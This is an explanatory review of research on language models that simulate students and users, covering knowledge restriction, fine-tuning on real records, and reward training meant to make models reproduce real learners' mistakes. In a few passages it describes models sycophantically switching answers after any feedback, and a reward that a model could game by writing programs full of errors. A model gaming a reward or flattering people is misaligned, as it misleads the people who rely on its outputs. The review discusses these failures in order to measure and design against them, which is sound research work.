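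For each question, a program draws random numbers to decide whether the student knows each required item and whether they slip when using it. The student answers correctly only if every required step succeeds. Suppose a question needs two steps, and an average student has a 60% chance of knowing each. With a 5% chance of a slip, each step succeeds 57% of the time, so the student gets the question right about 32% of the time. The program decides the result, and the language model only writes an explanation to fit it.

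In one question, Alan wants to spend $5 less on petrol each week. His car travels 25 miles per gallon and petrol costs $4 per gallon, so the correct equation for the number of miles he should cut, m, is (4/25)m = 5. If the student fails at converting units, the program can select the wrong option, (25/4)m = 5, and the model then writes an explanation containing that mistake.

The resulting scores followed the students' assigned abilities. The near-expert got 85.2% right, the average student 57.8% and the struggling student 44.1%. The same model scored between 86.5% and 100% when it answered the questions itself under various prompts.

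This range is not very surprising, since the scores come from random draws with different probabilities. As a check, the researchers kept each student's number of errors the same but scattered the errors at random across the questions. The average scores were almost identical, but the errors no longer followed the students' weaknesses. With SSKG, a student who was weak on early material had an error rate 21.7 percentage points higher on the weak skill than on the others, compared with 6.2 points higher when the errors were scattered.

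The designers' rules also affect the scores. In one version of the method, failing to recall a definition made the whole answer wrong. When the researchers changed this rule, accuracy rose by 14 to 19.5 points, depending on the simulated student. They had no answers from real students for comparison, so they couldn't determine which version was more realistic.

The specific mistakes are also less informative than the example of Alan's car suggests. The program chose a wrong option to match a particular failed step in only 19 of 1,895 simulated answers, fewer than 3% of the wrong answers. It picked the other wrong answers at random from the incorrect options.

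SSKG therefore avoids competency bias in the answers, but all the information about what makes a question hard has to come from the hand-checked lists and assigned probabilities. The language model contributes only the student's explanation. This may be enough for generating practice material, but an exam board would have to analyse every new question first and still couldn't be sure that real students would find the question equally hard.

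### Giving the simulator less knowledge

Other researchers try to reduce what the simulator knows. In *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling*, Moon, Rosé and Stamper (2026) use a two-billion-parameter model that is supposed to solve biology problems using only an editable list of facts. When it fails, a larger model adds the missing knowledge to the list. A teacher could later delete a fact to simulate a student who never learned it.

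The prototype solved 27 problems and accumulated 188 facts. It then failed on the next problem 150 times, and Moon and colleagues ended the experiment. They acknowledge that even a small model has some knowledge of its own, so its success doesn't prove that the list of facts was sufficient. They have not yet compared the prototype with real students.

*Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (Song, Guo and Lin, 2026) creates simulated students through machine unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. These students gave more novice-like answers than students simulated by prompting, and they recovered part of the lost knowledge when taught. *PS2* combines a strong model with a weaker one and varies the mixture to set the simulated student's level.

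### What the workarounds suggest about the cause

None of these results shows that preference tuning causes competency bias. Deleting a passage would make any model answer worse, including a base model, and SSKG's scores don't depend on the language model. *StudentSim* attributes the competence paradox to both the reasoning a model learned in pretraining and its tendency to be helpful. Withholding information limits the effects of both, so we can't use its success to separate the two causes.

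Models can evidently write a novice's mistakes when something outside the model determines that a mistake will occur, but they have much more trouble when they must both solve the problem and choose to get it wrong. When Wang and colleagues merged BEAGLE's planner and coder, error recurrence fell by 21 percentage points, although the underlying model's knowledge had not changed. With SSKG, the model's explanation matched the answer chosen for it in all 1,895 cases.

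The system built by Jiang and colleagues, which first predicts a particular student's response, supports the same conclusion, even though it withholds no knowledge from the model. One problem asks for the average speed of someone who walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15 metres per minute. The correct answer is 12. The model predicted that the student being simulated would average the two speeds, and the simulated student answered 12.5. Three other methods that used the same model to play the student all produced 12. The real student got the question wrong, but the data don't include that student's answer.

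Jiang and colleagues argue that a model needs to know the correct solution to predict where a student will depart from it. If so, knowledge is not in itself an obstacle to simulating a student. This fits the idea that models can produce human errors but rarely do when asked to play a student. Preference tuning could cause this, but so could instruction tuning, since both train the model to answer requests well.

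The bias remains whenever a restriction still lets the model solve the problem. A stronger model is more likely to find a bug without the error message or work around a forbidden library, which may be why BEAGLE's simulated students solved many more exercises with newer models. Even the single-pass reader's scores were further from those of real pupils with Gemini-3.7-Flash than with the cheaper Gemini model.

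## Fine-tuning on records of real people

Researchers can train a model further on what real people wrote, mistakes included, instead of restricting what it sees. This training makes simulated users and students talk and behave much more like real ones, but it has been less successful at reproducing students' particular mistakes.

### Training on the answer the person gave

Each training example pairs a context with a real response. For a pupil, the context might be a worksheet question and the pupil's earlier answers, and the response is what the pupil wrote next. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to this response by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. Researchers usually count only the response towards the loss, so the model learns to produce the pupil's answers rather than the worksheet questions.

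If the child wrote 351, the model learns to write 351, whether or not that is correct. Preference tuning can also make a slightly more common answer nearly certain, but this training does not. Suppose that among children with similar worksheets, 45% write 351, 40% write 251 and 15% write something else. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 1.01, the lowest possible. The preference-tuned model in the earlier example, which answered 251 83% of the time, would have an average loss of 1.48.

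In practice, training can fall well short of this ideal. In *KASER*, Duan, Fernandez and Lan (2026) trained a coding assistant on undergraduates' programs. They report that such training "often still results in the model generating correct code". They also measured how much the errors in each simulated program overlapped with those in the real student's program, where 1 means the same errors. On a set of Java exercises, the trained model scored 0.115, while the best prompt, used with a much larger model, scored 0.081.

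Competency bias can persist after training on real errors, possibly because the training started from an assistant that already had a strong tendency to write good code. With a base model, training would not have to overcome that tendency, although the model may still be able to solve the exercise.

### Learning the user's side of a conversation

*Flipping the Dialogue* tested how much the starting point for fine-tuning matters. It trained UserLM, a model that plays the user in conversations with AI assistants, to predict the user's messages in English conversations between real people and ChatGPT.

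Each training example gives the model a short summary of what the user wanted and the conversation so far. The model then predicts the user's next message or, after the assistant's last reply, a marker that ends the conversation. A conversation with three user messages therefore provides four examples, and the whole collection provided about a million. GPT-4o wrote the summaries, which leave out details because a simulator that is given every detail tends to repeat them.

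The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 7 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Before training, the base models predicted users' messages worse than their instruction-tuned versions in all eight comparisons, perhaps because the chat format was unfamiliar.

Training reversed this order. On conversations from a separate collection, models trained from base versions reached perplexities of 10.3 with one billion parameters and 7.4 with eight billion (lower is better) when they had the summary of the user's goal. Models trained from instruction-tuned versions reached 18.5 and 27.3. Starting from a larger model therefore helped with base versions but hurt with instruction-tuned ones. This is some of the best evidence that post-training itself interferes with simulating people, because the effect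 persisted through a million examples of human writing. But perplexity mostly reflects wording, and the study didn't measure mistakes in a school subject.

Six further measures compared the trained model's behaviour with that of prompted assistants:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM, 8B | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
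| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1) | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Likelihood of human writing, according to a detector | 0.0 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the original goal | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

The test of staying in role comes closest to measuring competency bias. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A person who needed to ask usually couldn't answer. GPT-4o left the user's role and offered an answer to its own question 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM.

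In the paper's tests of prompted models, GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini on three of the six measures and worse on the other three. The paper concludes that better assistants make worse simulators, but these results support a weaker claim, that making an assistant more capable doesn't reliably make it a better simulated user.

The researchers then had each simulator ask GPT-4o for help with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. The assistant succeeded 74.6% of the time when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% with UserLM. They consider the lower figure more realistic, but UserLM passed on less of the information needed for the task (77% compared with 85%) and often added demands of its own. No real users attempted the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from realistic behaviour and how much from UserLM explaining the tasks badly.

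### Records of psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of training on psychology experiments in *Centaur*. They transcribed 160 experiments into plain text, covering over 60,000 people and 10 million choices, and trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to predict the participants' responses. They kept the original model frozen and trained only small added components called low-rank adapters, equal to 0.15% of its size.

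Fine-tuning lowered the average loss from 0.58 to 0.44 for participants left out of the training data, which is equivalent to raising the probability the model assigned to each actual choice from 56% to 64%. Centaur's predictions also improved in experiments with a new story, structure or subject.

One of the new topics was logical reasoning, with questions based on a law school entrance test. The loss fell from 1.92 to 1.65, equivalent to raising the probability of the real response from about 15% to 19%. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a student solving problems, and Centaur's predictions remained weak.

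In their 2026 work on Psych-201, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a wider set of experiments that it had not seen. It fitted people's responses better by d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10), whereas instruction tuning had worsened the fit by 0.11 on average. The two figures come from different models and experiments, but they suggest that post-training on the right data can make a model more human-like.

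*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that interpreting the results of a model like Centaur requires examining its training data carefully. Other critics suspect that Centaur mainly continues patterns in a participant's earlier choices.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this suspicion by training 14 base models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Centaur's data. They then replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases such as "a shape", and cut the instructions to a minimum, but kept the layout and the earlier choices. Across 27 experiments, the models' predictions fell below chance on average, so the models did rely on the content of the tasks.

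Model size made little difference on familiar experiments. Training cut the loss of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 0.731 to 0.528, and using a 14-billion-parameter model lowered it by only another 0.019. With larger adapters, the small model matched Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur.

Larger models were clearly better on 18 unfamiliar experiments. Only three of the 14 trained models beat an untrained 14-billion-parameter model on these, whereas all 14 had beaten it on familiar experiments. If the same holds for students, a small trained model might predict how new pupils will answer familiar types of question, but answers to unfamiliar types would be much harder to predict.

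### Replies from real tutoring sessions

Scarlatos and colleagues trained models on the students' side of 1,147 online maths tutoring conversations, from a dataset of about 1,900. They compared simulated and real replies on six aspects: the kind of move the student makes, whether the reply is correct, which error it contains, what it suggests about the student's learning, its language, and whether it would lead to the tutor's actual next message.

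After supervised training, the researchers also tried preference tuning. The trained model wrote several candidate replies at each point in a conversation, and the researchers scored how closely each one resembled the real student's reply. They then used DPO to favour the higher-scoring candidates, whether or not those candidates were correct.

| | GPT-4.1, simple prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | The same, plus DPO | GPT-4.1 with a summary of the student's behaviour |
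|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of move | 50.0% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 51.0% |
| Same correctness | 59.3% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 67.6% |
| Same error, when the student made one | 2.2% | 6.6% | 5.3% | 18.7% |
| Similar change in estimated knowledge (0–1) | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Similar meaning (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Fit with the tutor's next message (0–1) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

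An eight-billion-parameter model trained on about a thousand conversations imitated students better than GPT-4.1 did on most measures. GPT-4.1's slight advantage on correctness is misleading because most of the real answers were correct. The prompted models also usually answered correctly, so they often matched the student without predicting which answers the student would get wrong.

Supervised training tripled the share of errors the model reproduced, but it still missed more than 93% of them. Preference tuning lowered the share slightly. Scarlatos and colleagues suspect that the candidates contained the right error too rarely and so gave DPO few useful training examples. In the last column, GPT-4.1 had a summary of how the student behaved in the same conversation, including some of the mistakes, but still reproduced fewer than one error in five.

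Three people with experience teaching or tutoring maths checked some of the replies. They also rated the trained model's language as more like the students' than the prompted model's was. They put the rate of matching errors at 6.1% for the trained model and 4.1% for the prompted one. These percentages are consistent with three and two matches among 49 errors, so this check is weak evidence about whether training helps with errors.

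The trained model's replies were also too short, averaging 2.3 words compared with 4.1 for real students. Some real students were talkative and others sounded helpless throughout, but the model wrote in much the same way for all of them.

### One simulator for each student

*StudentSim* tries to capture these differences by training a separate simulator for each student. One student's records are too few to train on from scratch, so the researchers first train a four-billion-parameter assistant model on many students' records in one subject. They then make a copy for each student and continue training it on that student's records alone.

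They tested the method on chess players, English learners writing essays, and mathematics students. Fidelity measures how well a simulator matches the student's own behaviour. In chess, it is the share of the player's moves that the simulator predicts exactly. In English, it reflects how closely the simulator matches the frequency and types of the learner's errors. In maths, it is how often the simulator picks the same one of four options as the student.

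| | Chess | English | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the first stage | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Records in the first stage | 100,000 | 7,800 | 23,400 |
| Students with their own simulator | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Records per student in the second stage | 1,000 | 73 | 153 |
| Fidelity, prompted GPT-5.4 | 0.232 | 0.514 | 0.612 |
| Fidelity, trained simulators | 0.515 | 0.562 | 0.638 |
| Responsiveness, prompted GPT-5.4 | 0.719 | 0.595 | 0.710 |
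| Responsiveness, trained simulators | 0.907 | 0.642 | 0.918 |

The fidelity advantage is large in chess, which has by far the most data. Even there, Maia2, an older model built to predict human chess moves from a player's rating, scored 0.454. In maths, the trained simulators lead GPT-5.4 by about 26 answers out of 990. The maths score also combines right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often a simulator reproduces a student's mistake.

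Responsiveness measures how often a simulator moves from the student's wrong answer to the correct one after guidance from a tutor. A high score isn't necessarily realistic, because the guidance always points towards the right answer. The test resembles the targeted feedback in Do and colleagues' experiment, but includes no misaligned or generic feedback. A simulated student who corrected 92% of mistakes whatever the tutor said would score 0.92 for responsiveness and zero on the Selective Flip Score.

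The training data encourages this behaviour. About a fifth of the records in each training batch show a wrong answer, a tutor's guidance and then the correct answer. For chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance, and the correct answer came from a chess engine or an answer key. The real students never received this guidance, and some of them might have stayed confused. These records train the simulator to give up its student's mistakes whenever a tutor explains something, even though the rest of the training teaches it to make them.

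*StudentSim* also used the simulator from the first stage to train a chess tutor, rewarding guidance that led the simulated player to a better move. Eight competitive players found no misleading factual errors in 90.5% of the tutor's responses, compared with 75.7% for the tutor before this training and 71.6% for one trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student. They also rated its teaching higher.

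But the tutor reward based on the trained simulator also penalised wrong descriptions of the board and encouraged a particular teaching style, while the one based on GPT-5.4 did neither. The penalty could explain much of the gain in accuracy.

### Keeping a wrong rule where it belongs

In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model* (2024), an early paper on simulated students, Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk found that training on students' errors could make a model worse at other tasks. They trained Vicuna, an early open assistant, on the student's side of 648 biology tutoring conversations. The seven-billion-parameter version's accuracy on a separate grade-school science test fell from 53.2% to 40.6%. When they trained it on the tutor's side instead, its accuracy fell only to 52.1%.

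Accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge also barely changed, falling from 51.0% to 50.8%. The training therefore doesn't seem to have erased the model's knowledge in general. More likely, it made the model more prone to wrong answers in some settings. Sonkar and colleagues put special markers around each student reply in the training data so that the model would associate mistakes with the markers. This brought the science score back up to 45.5%, still well below its original level.

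Some of the same researchers studied single misconceptions in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*. They wrote a program that generates linear equations with worked solutions, which are either correct or apply one of 20 known wrong rules. A student who follows one of these rules multiplies only the second term in a bracket, turning 3(2x + 4) into 2x + 12 instead of 6x + 12.

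They first trained three small assistant models to solve the equations correctly, then trained them on one misconception at a time. Adding correct solutions to the training data largely stopped the models from applying the wrong rule where it didn't belong. For most misconceptions, a model could reproduce the wrong rule at least 90% of the time and still solve most other equations. In some cases, one correct example for every four wrong ones was enough.

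So a model can learn one misconception without losing its other skills, at least in this narrow part of algebra. Some misconceptions take much more training than others. In *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (2024), models learned one wrong rule with 94.5% accuracy from 100 examples, while other rules were harder to learn.

Learning ten misconceptions together harmed the models' accuracy less than learning one. As the number of examples of each misconception grew from 100 to 800, the models reproduced the wrong rules more often when asked, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. The researchers suggest that seeing many different errors helps a model separate wrong reasoning from right, but they didn't test this explanation.

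The result also weakens an argument in the 2024 work that simulating many students would take many models. That argument rested on the assumption that one model would struggle to hold contradictory misconceptions. Four of the ten rules give different wrong answers to 2x = 6 (8, 6, −4 and ⅓).

The models needed training examples that showed the working. Models trained on final answers alone reproduced the misconception less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. A wrong final answer doesn't show which step went wrong. This could be one reason *StudentSim* gained so little in maths, where its records contained students' answers but not their reasoning.

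The worked solutions were synthetic, however, and contained the same wrong rule every time. Real children make slips, use several rules at once and change their minds. The experiment shows that a model can learn a misconception from consistent examples, but not that it could learn one from a real child's exercise book.

### Do realistic simulators train better assistants?

Developers increasingly train assistants in conversation with simulated users, so an assistant could learn the wrong habits from an unrealistic simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by training copies of the same three-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users, while keeping the judges, scoring rules and training method the same.

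Three simulators were assistant models prompted to play a user. The first had only a goal and some advice on how users behave. The second began with a real user's opening message. The third had a persona, such as an impatient user who expects quick answers. The fourth was the same underlying model, trained with supervision on real users' messages, much as UserLM was.

In the main test, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user beat the original assistant 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of the time against the original and 57.3% of the time against the assistant trained with the role-playing user.

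Suh and colleagues then used a benchmark of 1,024 real requests to compare more simulators:

| Simulated user during training | Wins against the original assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-play, goal only | 55.4% |
| Role-play, real opening message | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% |
| Role-play with personas, newer 32B model | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned, 7B | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned, 14B | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned, 32B | 75.0% |

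Role-play with personas worked better than the simplest role-play. But the assistant trained with personas was about level with the one trained with real opening messages, winning 51.0% of direct comparisons. Using a larger or newer model for role-play did not improve results by a statistically significant amount. For models fine-tuned to act as users, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made little difference, but the 32-billion-parameter version produced a clearly better assistant. This supports the broader pattern in *Flipping the Dialogue*, where scale helped models trained to be users but didn't reliably help assistants playing them.

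The role-play-trained assistants seem to have adapted to one kind of user. With a simulator like the one used in their training, they scored almost as well as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. With the fine-tuned user, they scored lower, and for the assistant trained with real opening messages, the gap widened as conversations went on. A developer who tests an assistant only with the simulator used to train it would miss this difference.

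The benefit was also largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues think success in mathematics and coding depends mostly on the assistant's ability to solve the problem. Realism might matter more for a maths tutor, which has to respond to the learner's confusion as well as know the answer. The study didn't test tutoring or measure whether anyone learned.

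All of the fine-tuned user simulators started from instruction-tuned models. Starting from base models might have produced even better ones, but Suh and colleagues didn't try it.

### Scarce records, privacy and new subjects

Records of individual students are scarcer than chat logs. Half of the learners in the collection of English essays used in *StudentSim* had written three essays or fewer. Records of rare misconceptions are especially scarce. The models in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* learned only one of ten misconceptions to the required standard when trained on 80 examples of each. A class of 20 or 30 pupils would not provide even 80 examples of each, so researchers would probably have to combine records from several schools.

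Researchers can generate artificial errors instead. *PS²* (2026) trains its weaker model this way, without any real students' answers. But, like a prompt that lists known misconceptions, artificial errors can't reveal mistakes that researchers don't already expect.

Privacy concerns make it harder to combine real records, especially when they include a child's working as well as final answers. The misconception study suggests secure facilities where researchers can analyse records without taking them away, or federated learning, in which each school trains on its own data and shares only changes to the model. Neither removes every concern, because a simulator trained to reproduce one pupil's mistakes describes that pupil's weaknesses in detail, even without a name.

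More records of the same kind may not help much. When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled their training data, adding participants but no new experiments, each doubling improved their largest model less than the one before. They think a wider range of experiments would probably help more.

For students, the equivalent would be records from more topics and question types. *StudentSim* trained separately for chess, English and maths, and Scarlatos and colleagues used only maths conversations. None of these studies trained a simulated student on one school subject and tested it on another. An exam board with a new subject would therefore first have to collect answers from real students, the expense it hoped to avoid by simulating them.

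## Training with rewards for faithful errors

Preference tuning raises the probability of responses that earn more reward, so it can also teach a model to make errors if researchers reward the answer a particular learner would give rather than the best one.

Choosing what to reward is difficult. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, rewarding the model for overall similarity to real students' replies slightly lowered the share of the students' errors that it reproduced. Other researchers have therefore rewarded narrower behaviors: changing an answer only when the feedback justifies it, scoring at a stated level of ability, or making the same errors as a particular student.

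### Training a student to change its mind selectively

In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do and colleagues trained two assistant models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to correct a mistake after feedback on the actual misconception but not after irrelevant or generic feedback. Models that were only prompted had corrected the mistake after almost any feedback.

The first stage was supervised training on invented demonstrations. For each problem, GPT-4o-mini wrote three student replies to each kind of feedback. After targeted feedback, the student had to engage with the explanation and reach the correct answer. After the other two kinds, the student could defend the wrong answer, keep it without much comment or express confusion. For example, a student defending 63 as the answer to 182 − 125 might point out that 5 − 2 = 3 and 8 − 2 = 6, and ask what is wrong with subtracting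 the smaller digit from the larger.

GPT-4o-mini then checked the replies, and the researchers discarded any that broke these rules. They removed 0.2% of the replies on Malrule and 14.6% on Eedi, where the misconceptions are more finely divided. This left 7,096 demonstrations for Malrule and 6,038 for Eedi.

Do and colleagues then tried two ways of improving the supervised models. One was DPO, using pairs that each contained an approved reply and a rule-breaking reply from the supervised model. After misaligned feedback, the rejected reply was usually a correct answer. For example, a reply in which the student insisted on 63 would be preferred to one that clearly explained why the answer is 57, because nothing the teacher said had justified the change.

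The other was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, four in this case, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. The reward depends only on the kind of feedback and whether the student ends up with the correct answer:

| Feedback | Student gives the correct answer | Student does not |
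|---|---|---|
| Targeted | +1 | −1 |
| Misaligned | −½ | +½ |
| Generic | −½ | +½ |

### Why the average reward is two thirds of SFS

Let F_T, F_M and F_G again be the shares of students who switch to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. The average reward for each kind is

targeted: F_T × 1 + (1 − F_T) × (−1) = 2F_T − 1

misaligned: F_M × (−½) + (1 − F_M) × ½ = ½ − F_M

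generic: F_G × (−½) + (1 − F_G) × ½ = ½ − F_G

If each kind makes up a third of the training prompts, the overall average is a third of the sum. The constants −1, ½ and ½ cancel, which leaves

average reward = (2F_T − F_M − F_G) / 3 = ⅔ × [F_T − (F_M + F_G)/2] = ⅔ × SFS

For example, a student with rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 has an SFS of 0.7 and earns 0.47 on average.

With the half-sized rewards, a student who always switches and a student who never switches both earn an average of zero. If every reward were plus or minus 1, the student who never switches would average a third of a point, because two of the three kinds of feedback call for keeping the wrong answer.

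However, standard GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards within its group, rather than simply maximising the average reward. All the replies in a group respond to the same feedback, and halving all their rewards makes no difference to the training. Do and colleagues report using standard settings, so their training may have favoured stubbornness more than the derivation suggests.

### Most of the reported gain came from demonstrations

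The table shows how much supervised training improved SFS over the reflective prompt.

| | SFS with the reflective prompt | Gain from supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Malrule | 0.01 | +0.555 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Malrule | 0.14 | +0.447 |
| Qwen3-4B, Eedi | 0.00 | +0.250 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Eedi | 0.08 | +0.090 |

The largest gain, about 0.56, came from a model that had scored almost zero. Supervised training made both models much less likely to correct themselves after misaligned or generic feedback, but they still usually did so after targeted feedback.

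DPO generally changed the supervised models' behaviour only slightly. GRPO did better in three of the four cases, where the models corrected themselves more often after targeted feedback but no more often after misaligned feedback. So GRPO doesn't seem to have made these models unresponsive to feedback. In the fourth case, Llama on Eedi, the model corrected itself more often after both kinds of feedback.

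The comparison between the two methods was uneven. DPO had only about 2,000 pairs for each model, and none involved generic feedback, because the supervised models already rarely corrected themselves after it.

Models trained on one dataset also improved substantially on the other, so they had learned more than the answers to particular problems. However, the same model wrote the targeted and misaligned feedback for both datasets, and the trained models may have learned to recognise its style.

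### Rewarding answers that fit a student's ability

Exam boards care more about which questions students of different abilities get wrong than about how a student reacts to feedback. In *SMART*, Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used DPO to make simulated students answer at a stated ability level. Their data were about 85,000 graded answers to 49 reading questions from American sixth-grade tests, and 10,834 first attempts at 50 Java exercises.

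They first trained a model to write each student's answer, given the question and a number for the student's ability. They then made preference pairs from real students' answers to the same question. In each pair, the preferred answer is one student's, and the rejected answer is another student's whose score would be less likely at the first student's ability.

The Rasch formula shows how this can make a wrong answer win. On a question of difficulty 0, a student with an ability of −1.5 is much more likely to be wrong than right. If that student answered wrongly, the wrong answer beats a correct one from someone else. For a student with an ability of 1.5, the chances are reversed, and the correct answer wins. (*SMART* uses related formulas that allow partial credit.)

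To predict how hard a new question is, the trained model writes answers for thousands of simulated students. A second trained model grades them, and the researchers estimate difficulty from the grades as if real students had taken the test. These are the correlations for the larger of the two models they trained, with three billion parameters:

| | Prompt only | Supervised training | Plus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
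| Stated ability and score, reading | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Stated ability and score, Java | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Predicted and real difficulty, reading | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Predicted and real difficulty, Java | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

DPO made the simulated students follow their stated ability much more closely. But it improved the difficulty predictions only slightly on reading and worsened them on Java by this measure, though the rank correlation on Java rose from 0.36 to 0.42. Each test used only about ten new questions, so small differences are weak evidence. *Take Out Your Calculators* reported higher correlations with prompts alone, but it used a different test and larger models, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

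DPO's reward in *SMART* depends only on an answer's score, so two wrong answers with the same score get the same reward, even if one contains a common misconception and the other is nonsense. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the model sometimes repeated the reading passage or wrote something irrelevant. They warn that the answers may not look realistic to people, which limits the model's use as a general student simulator.

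The pairs also leave out many surprising answers. If a weak student writes an unusually good answer, there may be no answer even less likely to pair it with. DPO therefore trains the model mostly on typical performances, and may make its simulated weak students perform poorly too consistently.

The simulator had the opposite of competency bias on questions that required students to summarise a passage or write an introduction. Even simulated students with a high stated ability tended to write incomplete answers, so the method overestimated how hard these questions were. The models may have been too small to do the task well.

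It is also unclear how far the method extends to other kinds of question. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training designed for written answers did not carry over naturally to multiple-choice questions. For these, its model instead learns to assign each option the probability that students of a given ability would choose it.

### Rewarding a student's own errors

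A student's score doesn't show which mistakes the student made, so *KASER* rewards the simulator for making the same ones. Duan and colleagues first use a student's earlier programs to estimate how well the student has mastered each programming skill. After supervised training, they use GRPO with three rewards, each from 0 to 1. The first measures how similar the simulated program is to the student's, the second measures how closely the errors in the two programs match, and the third measures how much the simulated program differs from the others in its group.

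*KASER* computes the reward by dividing the number of errors that the simulated program shares with the student's program by the number of distinct errors across both. If the reward counted only how many of the student's errors appeared, a model could cheat it by writing a program full of mistakes. For example, if the student forgot a return statement and wrote a faulty condition, a simulated program with exactly those two errors scores 1, while one with eight additional errors scores 0.2.

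The diversity reward addresses a different problem, the tendency of tuned models to write much the same answer every time.

This table gives the average overlap between the errors in one simulated program and those in the real student's program.

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt, larger model | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| Supervised training | 0.115 | 0.153 |
| All three rewards | 0.157 | 0.178 |
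| Without the error reward | 0.100 | 0.118 |
| Without the diversity reward | 0.104 | 0.123 |
| Without the similarity reward | 0.119 | 0.146 |

Training with all three rewards improved on supervised training, but dropping any one of them removed most or all of the gain. In one exercise, the supervised model wrote correct code for three students with very different skills, while *KASER* wrote correct code only for the strongest. For a student who had trouble with comparisons, it wrote "c = 13" where the program needed "c == 13", a typical beginner's mistake.

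Even so, *KASER* reproduced only about 20% of the students' logical errors in Java and 10% of their syntax errors, such as unbalanced brackets. Duan and colleagues suggest that it is hard to make language models forget syntax, though the coding model's earlier post-training could also be responsible.

The results were much better for whole classes. On problems left out of training, the researchers compared the set of errors made by all the simulated students with the set made by all the real ones. The overlap was 0.75 for Java and 0.82 for Python, compared with 0.34 and 0.30 for the best prompts. A teacher could therefore use *KASER* to anticipate which mistakes a class will make, but not which student will make them.

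*KASER* uses only each student's first attempt, while *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners* uses whole series of students' Python submissions, along with the feedback from running the code. Its models, trained with supervised learning and preference optimisation, imitated students' debugging better than prompted models did.

### Setting proficiency with a number

*PS²* controls the level of a simulated student without a reward. During text generation, it mixes an ordinary assistant model with a smaller, weaker model trained on mistakes that GPT-4o invented. Some of these mistakes come from misunderstanding a concept, and others from carrying out a procedure wrongly.

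At each step, both models give every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. *PS²* combines them using a number p between 0 and 1:

mixed score = (1 − p) × weak model's score + p × strong model's score

It then converts the mixed scores into probabilities in the usual way. At p = 0 the student writes exactly like the weak model, and at p = 1 exactly like the strong one.

Suppose there are only two possible answers to 325 − 74, each a single token. The weak model gives 251 a probability of 20%, and the strong model gives it 98%. Mixing the scores gives these probabilities:

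| p | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 251 | 20% | 48% | 78% | 93% | 98% |

Equal steps in p don't produce equal steps in accuracy, so p doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability. When real students' average scores are available, the researchers try many values of p on the same questions and choose the one whose accuracy is closest to each average. Otherwise, they space the values evenly.

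They compared the predicted difficulty of mathematics questions on Eedi with real students' results. With a three-billion-parameter strong model, the correlation was 0.38 for the best prompt, 0.43 for evenly spaced values of p and 0.44 for calibrated values. The simulated students' accuracy also stayed in the right order with three, five or seven levels. On science questions from new subject areas, however, the same model's correlation was lower than the best prompt's (0.22 against 0.27).

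It isn't clear how much the invented mistakes contribute. When the researchers left the weak model untrained, one measure of similarity to real students' answers got worse and another got slightly better. A small model makes plenty of mistakes even without training. p sets only how strong the student is, so a teacher couldn't use it to give Raphael his particular subtraction rule.

### What each method needs and what improved

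| | What training favours | Data from real students | Main improvement | Compared with real students? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues | Correcting an answer only after relevant feedback | No student replies to feedback | SFS up by 0.09 to 0.56 after supervised training | No |
| *SMART* | Scores that fit a stated ability | Thousands of graded answers | Students follow their stated ability | Yes, on question difficulty and the range of answers |
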